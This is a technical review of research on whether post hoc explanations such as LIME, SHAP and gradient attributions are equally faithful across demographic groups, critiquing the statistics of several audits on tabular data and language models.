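All four accuracy gaps shrank, but the trees' AUROC gaps grew. Reducing LSAC's demographic parity gap to about 1 point made the network predict a pass for over 99% of students, which any surrogate can imitate. In a separate experiment, the team trained the black boxes on equal numbers of people from each group, but LIME's mean gap on Adult barely changed, at 19.1 points.

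Even with the protected attribute withheld, the team could predict group membership from the remaining features much better than chance in every dataset. They then kept only features that shared no measurable information with the protected attribute. On MIMIC this left ten features, which predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing. The global surrogates' accuracy gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points.

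This suggests that group information contributes to the gaps, but the new black boxes predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so it was again easy for the surrogates to agree with them. The trees still had AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points. On LSAC, the same procedure produced models that gave every student the same prediction, so the gaps were trivially zero.

These experiments do not test other possible causes. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* that, without a study of the datasets' properties, it is unclear why retraining the surrogates narrowed the gaps on some datasets but not others.

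### Real gaps and sampling noise

Balagopalan and colleagues called a gap significant if it passed a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the five runs. The test ranks the five values by their distance from zero, and the p-value is how often random plus and minus signs would give a result at least as positive. Five values have 32 possible patterns of signs, so if all five are positive, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

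Neither measure of the accuracy gap can be negative, because the mean gap averages absolute differences and the maximum gap compares the worst-served group with an average that includes it. Five runs will therefore give five positive values unless one is exactly zero. A gap of 0.02 points in every run gets the same p-value as a gap of 20 points, so the test cannot distinguish a real gap from sampling noise.

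The five runs also appear to have used the same test set, because the logistic regression's accuracy on the recidivism data had a standard deviation of 0.0 across runs. If each run had used a new sample of 615 test defendants, the accuracy would have varied by about 2 points by chance. The reported spread therefore reflects randomness in training and in LIME's artificial inputs, but not in which people were in the test set.

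In small samples, chance alone can produce a gap in measured accuracy between groups. Suppose a surrogate is equally good for two groups, one of 360 defendants and one of 240, and disagrees with the model about 30 of the 600. If those 30 are spread across the groups at random, the measured gap will average about 1.4 percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects many common summaries of group differences, including the largest deviation from the average. It is worst when some groups are small. They proposed measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling noise would be expected to add. For K groups with n<sub>k</sub> people each, the corrected variance is

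$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (L_k - \bar L)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{L_k(1-L_k)}{n_k}$$

Here L̄ is the plain average of the groups' fidelities. In the three-group example above, the correction reduces the standard deviation between groups only from 13.2 to 12.6 points, because the differences are large. It can remove a small gap entirely. When Lum and colleagues examined an income classifier trained on Adult, standard 95% intervals suggested that its true positive rate varied by race and by age. After correction, the intervals included zero. (The intervals need a further correction, because resampling the data to calculate them adds noise of its own.)

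A permutation test would check each gap. The auditor keeps the surrogate's results, shuffles the group labels among the people in the test set and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The comparison is fair because the shuffled gaps, like the real one, cannot be negative, and the groups keep their sizes. In the example with 600 defendants, nearly one shuffle in five would give a gap of 2.4 points or more, the size of LIME's gap on the recidivism data.

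DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that shuffling can mislead when groups differ in some way other than the one under test. Two groups might have the same mean error but different spreads, for example, and a simple permutation test could reject too often. They recommend dividing the difference between the groups by its estimated standard error before shuffling:

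$$T = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

The bars stand for group averages and s for the standard deviation within a group. The simple version is enough for accuracy with two groups, because each person's result is either agreement or disagreement, so the average determines the standard deviation. Mean error and AUROC need the adjusted version. The team's code (MLforHealth's *ExplanationsSubpopulations*) and three of the four datasets are public, so others could run these tests.

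A rough calculation of standard errors shows which gaps are probably real. Adult has about 4,900 test people, so the standard error of a difference between the sexes is at most 1.5 points, and the 20.6-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. On MIMIC, with about 2,100 test patients and a fidelity near 95%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so LIME's gaps of 1.1 and 1.4 points could be due to chance. On LSAC, a racial group with 2% of the students would have only about 41 people in the test set, and even at 90% fidelity its standard error would be nearly 5 points. The shortfall of 21.4 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

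### A simulated admissions officer

To estimate the harm from fidelity gaps, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer at a law school. The officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation, and admits those who seem likely to pass. The chance of a correct decision depends on whether the model is right and whether the explanation is good:

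| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 0.928 | 0.90 |
| Model wrong | 0.650 | 0.68 |

The simulation treats fidelity as the share of good explanations, keeps the average at 85% and widens the maximum gap from 0 to 15 points. The team concluded that with 60,000 applicants a year, unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions.

The formula suggests that this number reflects a shift of wrong decisions from men to women rather than an increase in the total. Suppose half the applicants are women, the model is right 95% of the time for both sexes, and 100% of men but only 70% of women get good explanations. The table then implies about 227 more wrong decisions for women than for men, but the total is the same as if 85% of each sex got good explanations, because men gain as much as women lose. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist outside the team,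 told MIT News that a difference of around 1 percentage point may seem small but that the cumulative effects could be "life changing".

The values for good explanations come from an experiment on a very different task, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Some also saw LIME's explanations as highlighted words. Explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Workers were 88% accurate overall when they saw explanations of the predicted answer and 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's confidence, a difference that was not significant.

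The values for poor explanations, 0.90 and 0.68, are guesses. Balagopalan and colleagues reasoned that a poor explanation would help people notice a wrong prediction but make them doubt a right one. The simulated harm depends entirely on these guesses, because a fidelity gap would have no effect if poor explanations led to the same decisions as good ones. With the same values, poor explanations would lead to better decisions than good ones if the model were right less than about 52% of the time.

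The beer experiment offers only indirect evidence on this point. In a pilot, some workers were confused when the explanations did not seem to match the AI's behaviour. In the main study, replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy, but that comparison tested how convincing the explanations were, not how closely they matched the model.

Later studies with human participants have asked other questions. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) measured the demographic parity and accuracy of participants' predictions about whether applicants would complete their payments or be late, but it did not make the explanations less faithful for one group. Popoola and Sheppard cite a study in which students judged simple decision-tree explanations to be fairer than complex ones, even when the decisions were equally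 biased. That study measured perceptions of fairness, not the quality of decisions. Replacing the guesses in the simulation with data would take an experiment that randomly assigns decision-makers to explanations with equal or unequal fidelity across groups and counts their errors for each group.

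## The 2022 test of six attribution methods on five quality measures

Fidelity only measures whether a surrogate reproduces a model's predictions. Dai and colleagues tested the attributions themselves, using five quality measures to compare two groups of people in each dataset. They found significant differences in 30 of 162 comparisons, more than chance would normally produce. But each comparison used only ten numbers, and some of the differences probably come from the models rather than the explanations.

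### The five measures

φ(x) is the list of attributions for person x, and f(x) is the model's prediction for that person. The researchers score each person on each measure, then compare the groups' average scores.

Agreement with known weights applies only to logistic regression, where the size of a feature's weight w serves as its true importance. The measure is the share of the k most important features that the explanation also ranks in its top k:

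$$\text{agreement}(x) = \frac{|T_k(\phi(x)) \cap T_k(w)|}{k}$$

Here T<sub>k</sub> picks the k features with the largest absolute values. If an explanation's top five features include three of the model's top five, agreement is 0.6.

The prediction gap under noise is the faithfulness test described earlier, with x′ as the person after noise is added to all but the top five features:

$$\text{prediction gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

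A smaller gap is better.

Instability is the amount by which the attributions change when the person's data change slightly. This time x′ is a slightly altered copy of the person:

$$\text{instability}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[\sum_j |\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|\Bigr]$$

Inconsistency uses the same distance to compare repeated runs, r and s, on identical data. Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, can give different scores each time:

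$$\text{inconsistency}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s}\Bigl[\sum_j |\phi_j^{(r)}(x) - \phi_j^{(s)}(x)|\Bigr]$$

Complexity is the number of features whose attributions exceed a threshold t in size:

$$\text{complexity}(x) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|\phi_j(x)| > t\,\bigr]$$

The loan applicant's attributions were −0.08 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for years in job. If a second run gave −0.06, −0.17 and +0.10, the inconsistency would be 0.04. With a threshold of 0.09, the first explanation has a complexity of 2.

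The last three measures depend on the size of the attributions. Doubling every score in the example would double the inconsistency and raise the complexity to 3, although the features would keep the same order and proportions. A group could therefore appear to get worse explanations only because its predictions lie further from the average. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) deals with this by normalising the lists of attributions before comparing them. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses the same distance as the instability formula and turns it into a stability score between 0 and 1, but does not normalise the attributions first.

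Dai and colleagues hold that unequal complexity is not unfair in itself. A model may use more features for one group than for another, and a faithful explanation then has to list more of them. Shortening it to match the other group's would make it less accurate. A longer explanation may still be harder for an applicant to use, but that is a different problem from a wrong ranking or an unstable score.

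### Three datasets, two models and six methods

The researchers used German Credit, COMPAS and Student Performance, a dataset of Portuguese school pupils' grades. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset, and repeated the work on five splits of the data.

They tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and three other methods:

- Plain gradients use the gradient for each feature as that feature's score.
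- SmoothGrad averages these gradients over many noisy copies of the person's data.
- MAPLE uses a random forest to find training examples that resemble the person, then fits a linear model to them.

Six methods, three datasets and two models make 36 comparisons for each measure. The measure of agreement with known weights has only 18 comparisons, because a neural network has no single weight for each feature. The last column of the table shows how many significant results to expect by chance if 5% of comparisons gave a false alarm.

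| Measure | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with known weights | 18 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Prediction gap | 36 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Instability | 36 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Inconsistency | 36 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Complexity | 36 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Total | 162 | 30 | 8.1 |

(For one of the two measures with 11 significant results, the published p-values include 12 below 0.05.)

Overall, 18.5% of the comparisons were significant. The share was highest for integrated gradients, at 33.3%, followed by SHAP at 29.6%. It was lowest for MAPLE, at 3.7%.

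### Five averages against five

Each of the five splits gave one average per group, so each comparison was between two sets of five values. The researchers compared them with the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the values. It counts how often each group has the higher value across the 25 possible pairs of one value from each group.

There are 252 ways to arrange five values from each group in order. If the groups do not differ, all are equally likely, and only two separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Pairing each value in one group with each value in the other gives 25 pairs. The p-value is 0.016 if one group has the higher value in 24 pairs, 0.032 if it does in 23 and 0.056 if it does in 22. A result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if one group has the higher value in at least 23 pairs.

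Small differences can easily fail this test, even when they are consistent. Suppose the average prediction gaps for men in the five splits are 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, and the gap for women is 0.005 higher every time. Women get worse explanations in every split, but their value is higher in only 15 of the 25 pairs, so the p-value is 0.69.

The test does not detect the pattern because it does not account for which averages came from the same split. A paired test would use that information, but with five splits the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. It would need at least six splits to give one below 0.05.

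Even if the groups differ by one standard deviation of the variation between splits, the Mann–Whitney test will detect the difference only about one time in five. The 132 non-significant comparisons are therefore poor evidence that the explanations were equally good.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to individual scores instead of averages, which gives the test far more statistical power. It found significant differences in 72.4% of 5,040 results from language models.

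### False alarms

With 162 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce up to about eight significant results on average. The number is probably nearer five, because the possible p-values jump from 0.032 to 0.056, so a comparison without ties gives a false positive only 3.2% of the time. Plain gradients and integrated gradients also have no random step, so their explanations should be identical from run to run, and about a third of the inconsistency comparisons therefore could not be significant.

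Dai and colleagues report no correction for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction would divide 0.05 by 162, giving a threshold of 0.0003. No comparison could meet that threshold, because with five splits the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which requires complete separation of the groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, as it limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results, but no result would pass unless at least 26 comparisons had the smallest possible p-value.

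Results can remain significant after such a correction if the individual comparisons are strong enough. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations written by language models and reports that 34 disparities in the features those explanations mention remain significant after a correction of this type.

### Which conclusions survive

The total of 30 is too high to dismiss as chance, so some measured differences between groups are probably real. But the 30 results are not independent, because all six methods explained the same models, across only six combinations of dataset and model. Two unusual combinations could account for all 11 significant prediction gaps. The five splits also draw on the same people, so their averages are less independent than the test assumes.

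The evidence is strongest for the prediction gap and complexity. It is weaker for instability, where five significant results could come from a single model. The one significant result for inconsistency and the two for agreement with known weights could be due to chance.

Complexity accounts for more than a third of the significant results, although the researchers do not consider unequal complexity unfair in itself. Without it, 19 of 126 comparisons (15%) are significant. A third of all the comparisons use the German Credit dataset, where the recorded split between men and women is unreliable.

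The ranking of methods is less certain than the total. Integrated gradients have nine significant results out of 27 and SHAP has eight, but integrated gradients lead only because of the complexity measure. Without it, SHAP and plain gradients each have five significant results out of 21, and integrated gradients have four. MAPLE has only one significant result, which may mean that it treats the groups more equally or that its averages vary more between splits.

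Dai and colleagues also concluded that disparities are more likely when the model is complex and highly non-linear, but the results for the two models differ too little to support this. On the four measures that apply to both, 15 of 72 comparisons were significant for the neural network and 13 of 72 for logistic regression.

### A perfect ranking with unequal prediction gaps

Even a real difference in the prediction gap does not necessarily mean that one group gets worse explanations. For plain gradients and logistic regression on German Credit, the prediction gap differed between the groups (p = 0.032), but agreement with the known weights did not differ at all (p = 1.0).

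Logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to turn its weighted sum into a probability p, so the gradient for feature j is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,w_j$$

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for all of a person's features, so plain gradients rank the features correctly, by weight, for everyone in both groups.

The prediction gap still varies from person to person because the curve is steeper in the middle. Its slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, so the same small amount of noise in the lower-ranked features moves the prediction almost three times as far for a person at 0.5 as for a person at 0.9. If the model is more confident about men than women, women will have larger prediction gaps even though no better ranking exists. The difference on German Credit, if it isn't chance, probably arose this way.

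An evaluation could allow for this by comparing each person's prediction gap with the gap a random ranking gives for the same person. That would show how much the explanation improves on guessing, and whether the improvement is smaller for one group.

The same factor affects complexity. Plain gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident, so fewer of them exceed a fixed threshold. People with confident predictions will seem to get simpler explanations, although the model uses the same weights for everyone.

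### Why SHAP can fail

SHAP had no fidelity gap in the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, but it does not necessarily rank features by their weights. Even for a linear model, a feature's score also depends on how far the person's value is from the average, so a feature with a large weight scores zero if the value is average, and one with a small weight can rank first if the value is unusual.

The bank's model gives years in job the largest weight, 0.020, compared with 0.010 for debt and 0.008 for income. SHAP ranks debt first for our applicant, whose debt is far above average. If the test compares only the top feature, SHAP's agreement with the weights is zero.

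The weights are also a questionable standard because they depend on the units. If the bank recorded job history in months, the weight for job history would fall to 0.0017, the smallest of the three, while SHAP's scores would stay the same. Rescaling all features to a common range removes the arbitrary choice of units, but SHAP will still rank features differently from the weights.

SHAP has a similar disadvantage on the prediction gap. Suppose a tester keeps only the top feature and adds noise with a standard deviation of one unit to each of the others. The noise affects the prediction in proportion to the weights, so the test favours keeping years in job. If the tester instead sets the other features to their averages, debt is the better choice:

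| Feature kept | Typical shift with noise on the others | Shift with the others set to average |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job, the largest weight | 0.013 | 0.23 |
| Debt, SHAP's top feature | 0.022 | 0.02 |

The second kind of test resembles the one Chen and colleagues used on loan data, in which they set top-ranked features to their averages. The way the tester alters the data can therefore affect which ranking appears more faithful.

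*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark from the same research group, confirms that SHAP scores poorly on both measures. It tested logistic regressions on Adult and on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 records about home-equity credit. The methods included gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the person's value for that feature. Higher agreement and a lower prediction gap are better.

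| Ranking | Agreement, HELOC | Agreement, Adult | Prediction gap, HELOC | Prediction gap, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.188 | 0.098 | 0.130 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.359 | 0.096 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.073 | 0.065 |

SHAP and gradient × input have almost the same scores, and both multiply a weight by a value that depends on the person. Integrated gradients matched the weights perfectly on both datasets, which would be very unlikely if the software had multiplied by the distance from the baseline, as the original formula does. Two studies that report results for "integrated gradients" may therefore have tested different calculations.

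Agarwal and colleagues found that the prediction gap differed most noticeably between men and women for SHAP and gradient × input on Adult. This is expected from the formulas, because both methods use each person's own values. If incomes, ages or working hours are distributed differently in the two groups, the methods' rankings can depart further from the weights in one group than in the other.

Whether such a difference harms anyone depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model is most sensitive to would get wrong answers more often for one group. A refused applicant who wants to know which of their circumstances counted against them needs SHAP's answer. For our applicant, SHAP correctly identifies debt.

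## The 2025 test of gender gaps in explanations of language models

The 2022 audits examined explanations of models that use tabular data. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations of language models are equally good for men and women. They found significant gaps about four times as often as Dai and colleagues had. Much of this difference comes from larger samples and from a dataset in which the model's task is to predict gender. They also conclude that the attribution methods are partly to blame, but their evidence for this is weaker.

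### Attributions for words

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. An attribution gives each token a score. For text, LIME and SHAP hide tokens instead of altering the entries in a table. Gradient methods compute a value for each number in an embedding, then combine these values into one score per token.

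The usual way to test such scores is to remove words. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for text x, and r for the words with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 that "She is cynically false about her childhood" describes a woman, and the explanation ranks "she" and "her" highest. If the probability falls to 0.40 without those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.59. If the probability is 0.97 with those two words alone, sufficiency is 0.02. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate a better explanation. Dhaini and colleagues averaged each measure over ten cut-offs for what counts as a high attribution score.

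A text with missing words may look unlike anything the model met in training. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) therefore introduced soft versions, which blank out random parts of each embedding instead of whole words. Soft comprehensiveness blanks out more of the high-scoring tokens, and soft sufficiency more of the low-scoring ones. With x′ as the altered text, the formulas are

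$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\, f(x) - f(x')), \qquad \text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\, f(x) - f(x'))$$

Higher is better for both. (Dhaini and colleagues treat lower soft sufficiency as better, which is right for the ordinary version but not for this formula.)

The remaining three measures do not test whether the scores are correct:

- The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are. It is 0 if all tokens have equal scores and approaches 1 if a single token in a long text has the whole score. Four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 have a Gini index of 0.45.
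- Sparsity is the share of tokens with scores of at least 0.1 in size, so a lower value usually means a simpler explanation.
- Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the scores that a small change to the input can cause. The instability measure in the 2022 test used the average change instead.

### The sentences and the models

Two of the four datasets are versions of GECO, which was introduced in *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) and built from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books. Each sentence has a male and a female form that differ only in gendered words. GECO also has non-binary forms, which Dhaini and colleagues did not use. In GECO-ALL, every gendered word changes. In GECO-SUBJ, only words for the subject change, so "She takes her to a hospital" becomes "He takes her to a hospital". Each dataset has 1,610 pairs, and the model has to identify the gender.

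For the third dataset, Dhaini and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,675 pairs of sentences, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The task is to classify whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. The fourth dataset is COMPAS, with each defendant's record turned into a line of text. It covers 1,175 women and 4,997 men, and their records are not paired.

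The five models were TinyBERT, BERT, GPT-2, FairBERTa and RoBERTa-large, which are small by current standards, at 14 million to 355 million parameters. FairBERTa's developers had trained it on text with altered gender words to reduce bias. The researchers fine-tuned each model five times on each dataset, continuing its training on the new task. They then applied LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients × input.

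Four datasets, five models, six methods, seven measures and five runs make 4,200 tests. Another 840 came from BERT and GPT-2 models trained from scratch on GECO. Each test compared the scores of individual male and female texts using the Mann–Whitney test. The researchers also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_M - \bar x_F}{\sqrt{(s_M^2 + s_F^2)/2}}$$

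### The results

Of the 5,040 tests, 3,647 (72.4%) were significant at the 0.05 level, and 2,761 of those (54.8% of all tests) also had an effect size (d) of at least 0.2. A d of 0.2 is small. If the scores follow bell curves, it means that a random text from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group 56% of the time.

The share of tests that reached both thresholds was 60% for integrated gradients × input, 59% for SHAP and 57% for LIME. It was about 51% for plain gradients and gradient × input, and 49% for integrated gradients.

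The next table gives the percentage of significant tests for each dataset, calculated from the study's counts. (Those counts add up to 3,515, or 69.7%, slightly fewer than the published total.)

| Measure | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS | GECO, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 87 | 58 | 67 | 93 |
| Sufficiency | 86 | 85 | 59 | 87 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 97 | 14 | 37 | 93 |
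| Soft sufficiency | 98 | 19 | 43 | 93 |
| Gini index | 70 | 68 | 65 | 83 |
| Sparsity | 49 | 40 | 57 | 76 |
| Sensitivity | 91 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| All measures | 83 | 48 | 55 | 83 |

Dhaini and colleagues expected gaps to be most common where gender matters most to the task. The results on GECO fit this expectation, but significant gaps were slightly more common on COMPAS, where gender matters least, than on the stereotype sentences. Men and women in COMPAS have different criminal records, so some of those gaps may reflect the records rather than gender.

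The study suggests that larger models such as RoBERTa may have fewer gaps. On COMPAS, 29% of RoBERTa's tests were significant, compared with 48% to 69% for the other models, but RoBERTa had failed to learn the task and gave every defendant the same prediction. On the stereotype sentences, where it learned the task in most runs, 50% of its tests were significant, the same share as for GPT-2 and more than for BERT.

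### Hundreds of sentences or five averages

Each GECO test set has about 320 sentences per gender, whereas Dai and colleagues had five averages per group. If the true effect size is 0.2, a Mann–Whitney test detects it about 17% of the time with 50 sentences per group, 70% with 320 and 99% with 1,000. With enough sentences, almost any difference becomes significant. Because the share of significant tests depends heavily on the size of the test set, effect sizes are a better basis for comparing studies.

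Chance alone would produce about 250 significant results in 5,040 tests, far fewer than the study found, so false positives are a minor problem here. But the tests are not all independent. On the stereotype sentences, the five runs of FairBERTa gave effect sizes that were identical to two decimal places for nearly every measure, so they appear to be one result counted five times.

A test on individual sentences shows whether one trained model has a gap, while comparing averages across several trainings shows whether the gap tends to go the same way each time. For FairBERTa on GECO-SUBJ, all five runs had significant gaps in both soft measures. With plain gradients, the effect size for one of these measures averaged −0.21 with a standard deviation of 1.07. With a spread that wide, some of these significant gaps must have favoured men and others women. A comparison of the five averages would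 probably have found no gap.

A company that uses a single model needs to know about that model's gap, whichever gender gets the worse explanations. But a claim that an attribution method disadvantages women needs evidence that the gap persists when the model is retrained.

### Paired sentences

GECO and the stereotype set contain matched pairs, but the researchers pooled all the male scores and all the female scores before testing them. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the difference within each pair, would suit these datasets better because taking differences removes most of the variation caused by sentence length and difficulty.

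Suppose the effect size is 0.1 and the scores of paired sentences have a correlation of 0.8. With 320 pairs, the average difference is about 1.3 standard errors from zero in an unpaired test, which is not significant, but about 2.8 in a paired test, which is. A paired test would therefore probably find more gaps than the study reports. It would also show how much a score changes when only the gender changes.

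COMPAS has no pairs because the researchers did not want to invent defendants whose true outcomes nobody knows. But explaining a prediction does not require the true outcome, so an evaluator could change "male" to "female" in each record, explain both predictions and compare the explanations, using the probability of the predicted answer instead of the probability of the correct answer.

### Perfect explanations with a gender gap

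A paired test would not reveal what causes a gap. In GECO, even perfect explanations can have unequal comprehensiveness. Suppose the explanations of both sentences in a pair correctly rank the gendered words highest. Removing those words leaves the same text in both cases, such as "is cynically false about childhood", so the model must give the same output for both. Let q be the probability of "male" for that remaining text, and let p<sub>M</sub> and p<sub>F</sub> be the probabilities of the correct answers for the full sentences. Then

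$$C_M = p_M - q, \qquad C_F = p_F - (1-q), \qquad C_M - C_F = (p_M - p_F) + (1 - 2q)$$

If the model is 99% sure of both full sentences and q is 0.7, comprehensiveness is 0.29 for the man and 0.69 for the woman. The gap is 0.40, although neither explanation contains an error. It disappears only if q is 0.5.

Training does not force q to equal 0.5, because every training sentence contains a gendered word. A model can even solve the task by detecting only female words and predicting "male" when there are none. If q varies between training runs, the direction of the gap can also change.

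The soft measures show signs of this problem. In the GECO results, female sentences generally had higher soft comprehensiveness and male sentences had higher soft sufficiency. Better explanations for one gender should raise both measures for that gender. This split would arise if blanking out any part of the text lowered the model's confidence more for female sentences. The gaps also barely depended on the attribution method. For FairBERTa on GECO-SUBJ, all six methods had an average effect size between −0.15 and −0.21 on one soft measure. Dhaini and colleagues note that the model seems to influence the direction of faithfulness gaps more than the method does.

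Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe a related problem in comparisons between models. They constructed two linear models with four inputs each and gave both the correct attributions. When they removed the inputs from most to least important, the average drop in output was 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other, because the second relied mainly on a single input. The best possible score also varies between texts, so it can differ between men and women within one model.

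Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking of the words could achieve for the same text and model, and to rescale the actual score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The best possible ranking then scores 1 for both sentences in a pair, whatever the value of q. Trying every ranking is feasible only for short texts, since 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues also offer a faster approximation. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler correction, dividing each faithfulness score by the score of a random attribution.

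Because the gendered words in GECO are known, explanations can also be tested without removing any words. Wilming and colleagues measured mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls on the gendered words. Comparing this share between the male and female versions of each sentence would avoid the problem with q. The comparison would still be valid only if the model relies on the gendered words in both versions, which is false for a model that uses only the female ones.

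### Do the methods cause the gaps?

Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO to remove any bias from pretraining. On the two GECO datasets, 83% of the tests were significant, compared with 84% for the fine-tuned versions. The researchers concluded that the attribution methods themselves can contribute to the gaps.

The experiment shows that biased text in earlier training is not necessary for most of the gaps, though it may matter for sensitivity, where the share of significant tests fell from 93% to 55% for these two models. But the experiment does not rule out the models as the cause. A new model starts with different random embeddings for "he" and "she" and is then trained to give opposite answers to them, so it must distinguish the two words to do the task. Separating the causes requires experiments that vary the data and the model independently, as the simulations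 by Mhasawade and colleagues do.

RoBERTa's results on GECO are better evidence that the explanation method affects whether a gender gap appears. For the Gini index and sparsity, LIME and SHAP had significant gaps in 39 of 40 tests, while the four gradient methods had them in 8 of 80. The model and the sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the method. These two metrics measure how concentrated the scores are, so the results do not show which methods represent the model accurately.

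### Preferences for words and positions

A method could create a gap by scoring certain words higher whether or not the model relies on them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this kind of bias using BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT. They trained the models on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no word or position carried any information. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should rank every position first equally often.

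The researchers measured how far attributions departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.66 for position with ModernBERT and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.07 with the same model. Some methods also favoured particular tokens. On sequences of varied punctuation marks, plain gradients scored 0.56 for this preference with ModernBERT, compared with 0.18 for integrated gradients.

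Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because the models had learned nothing and removing words hardly changed their predictions. The two metrics therefore did not identify plain gradients as the most biased method. Kamp and colleagues also tested models that had learned to recognise statements about causes in real text. They put the same three sentences in every possible order and recorded which one contained the top-scoring word. For texts about causes, the score for preferring certain positions with ModernBERT was 0.11 for SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

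A method's preference for certain positions is unlikely to explain the gaps in GECO, because "he" and "she" usually occupy the same place in both versions. A preference for certain words could explain some of them, if a method tends to score "he" higher than "she". Kamp and colleagues did not test gendered words, but researchers could easily extend their design by training models on random sequences containing "he" and "she", again with random labels, and checking which word each method ranks first.

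### Explanations written by large language models

Two studies from 2026 cover larger models and other protected attributes, but they examine explanations that the models write, not attribution scores for words. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify decisions in hiring, medicine, credit and law. The prompts in each pair differed only in details, such as a name, that signalled gender, race, age or religion. Across 400 pairs, the explanations differed significantly in length, tone, certainty and vocabulary.

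Those results are weak evidence of unfairness, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute differences were above zero. Almost any variation in wording passes such a test, just as any fidelity gap did in the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would show how much the wording varies even when the group stays the same. Veldanda also examined signed differences, which can show which group is worse off, and found no single pattern of harm across gender, race, age and religion.

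*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* has a stronger design. Five language models wrote explanations for people whom another model had turned down, using each person's three most important SHAP scores. The researchers disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or changed the value of one. If changing an attribute changes the explanation, that attribute is the cause, whereas a gap that remains when the attributes are withheld comes from the person's other characteristics.

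Errors about the SHAP scores mostly had the second cause. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o mini correctly described the direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had no significant gaps in faithfulness.

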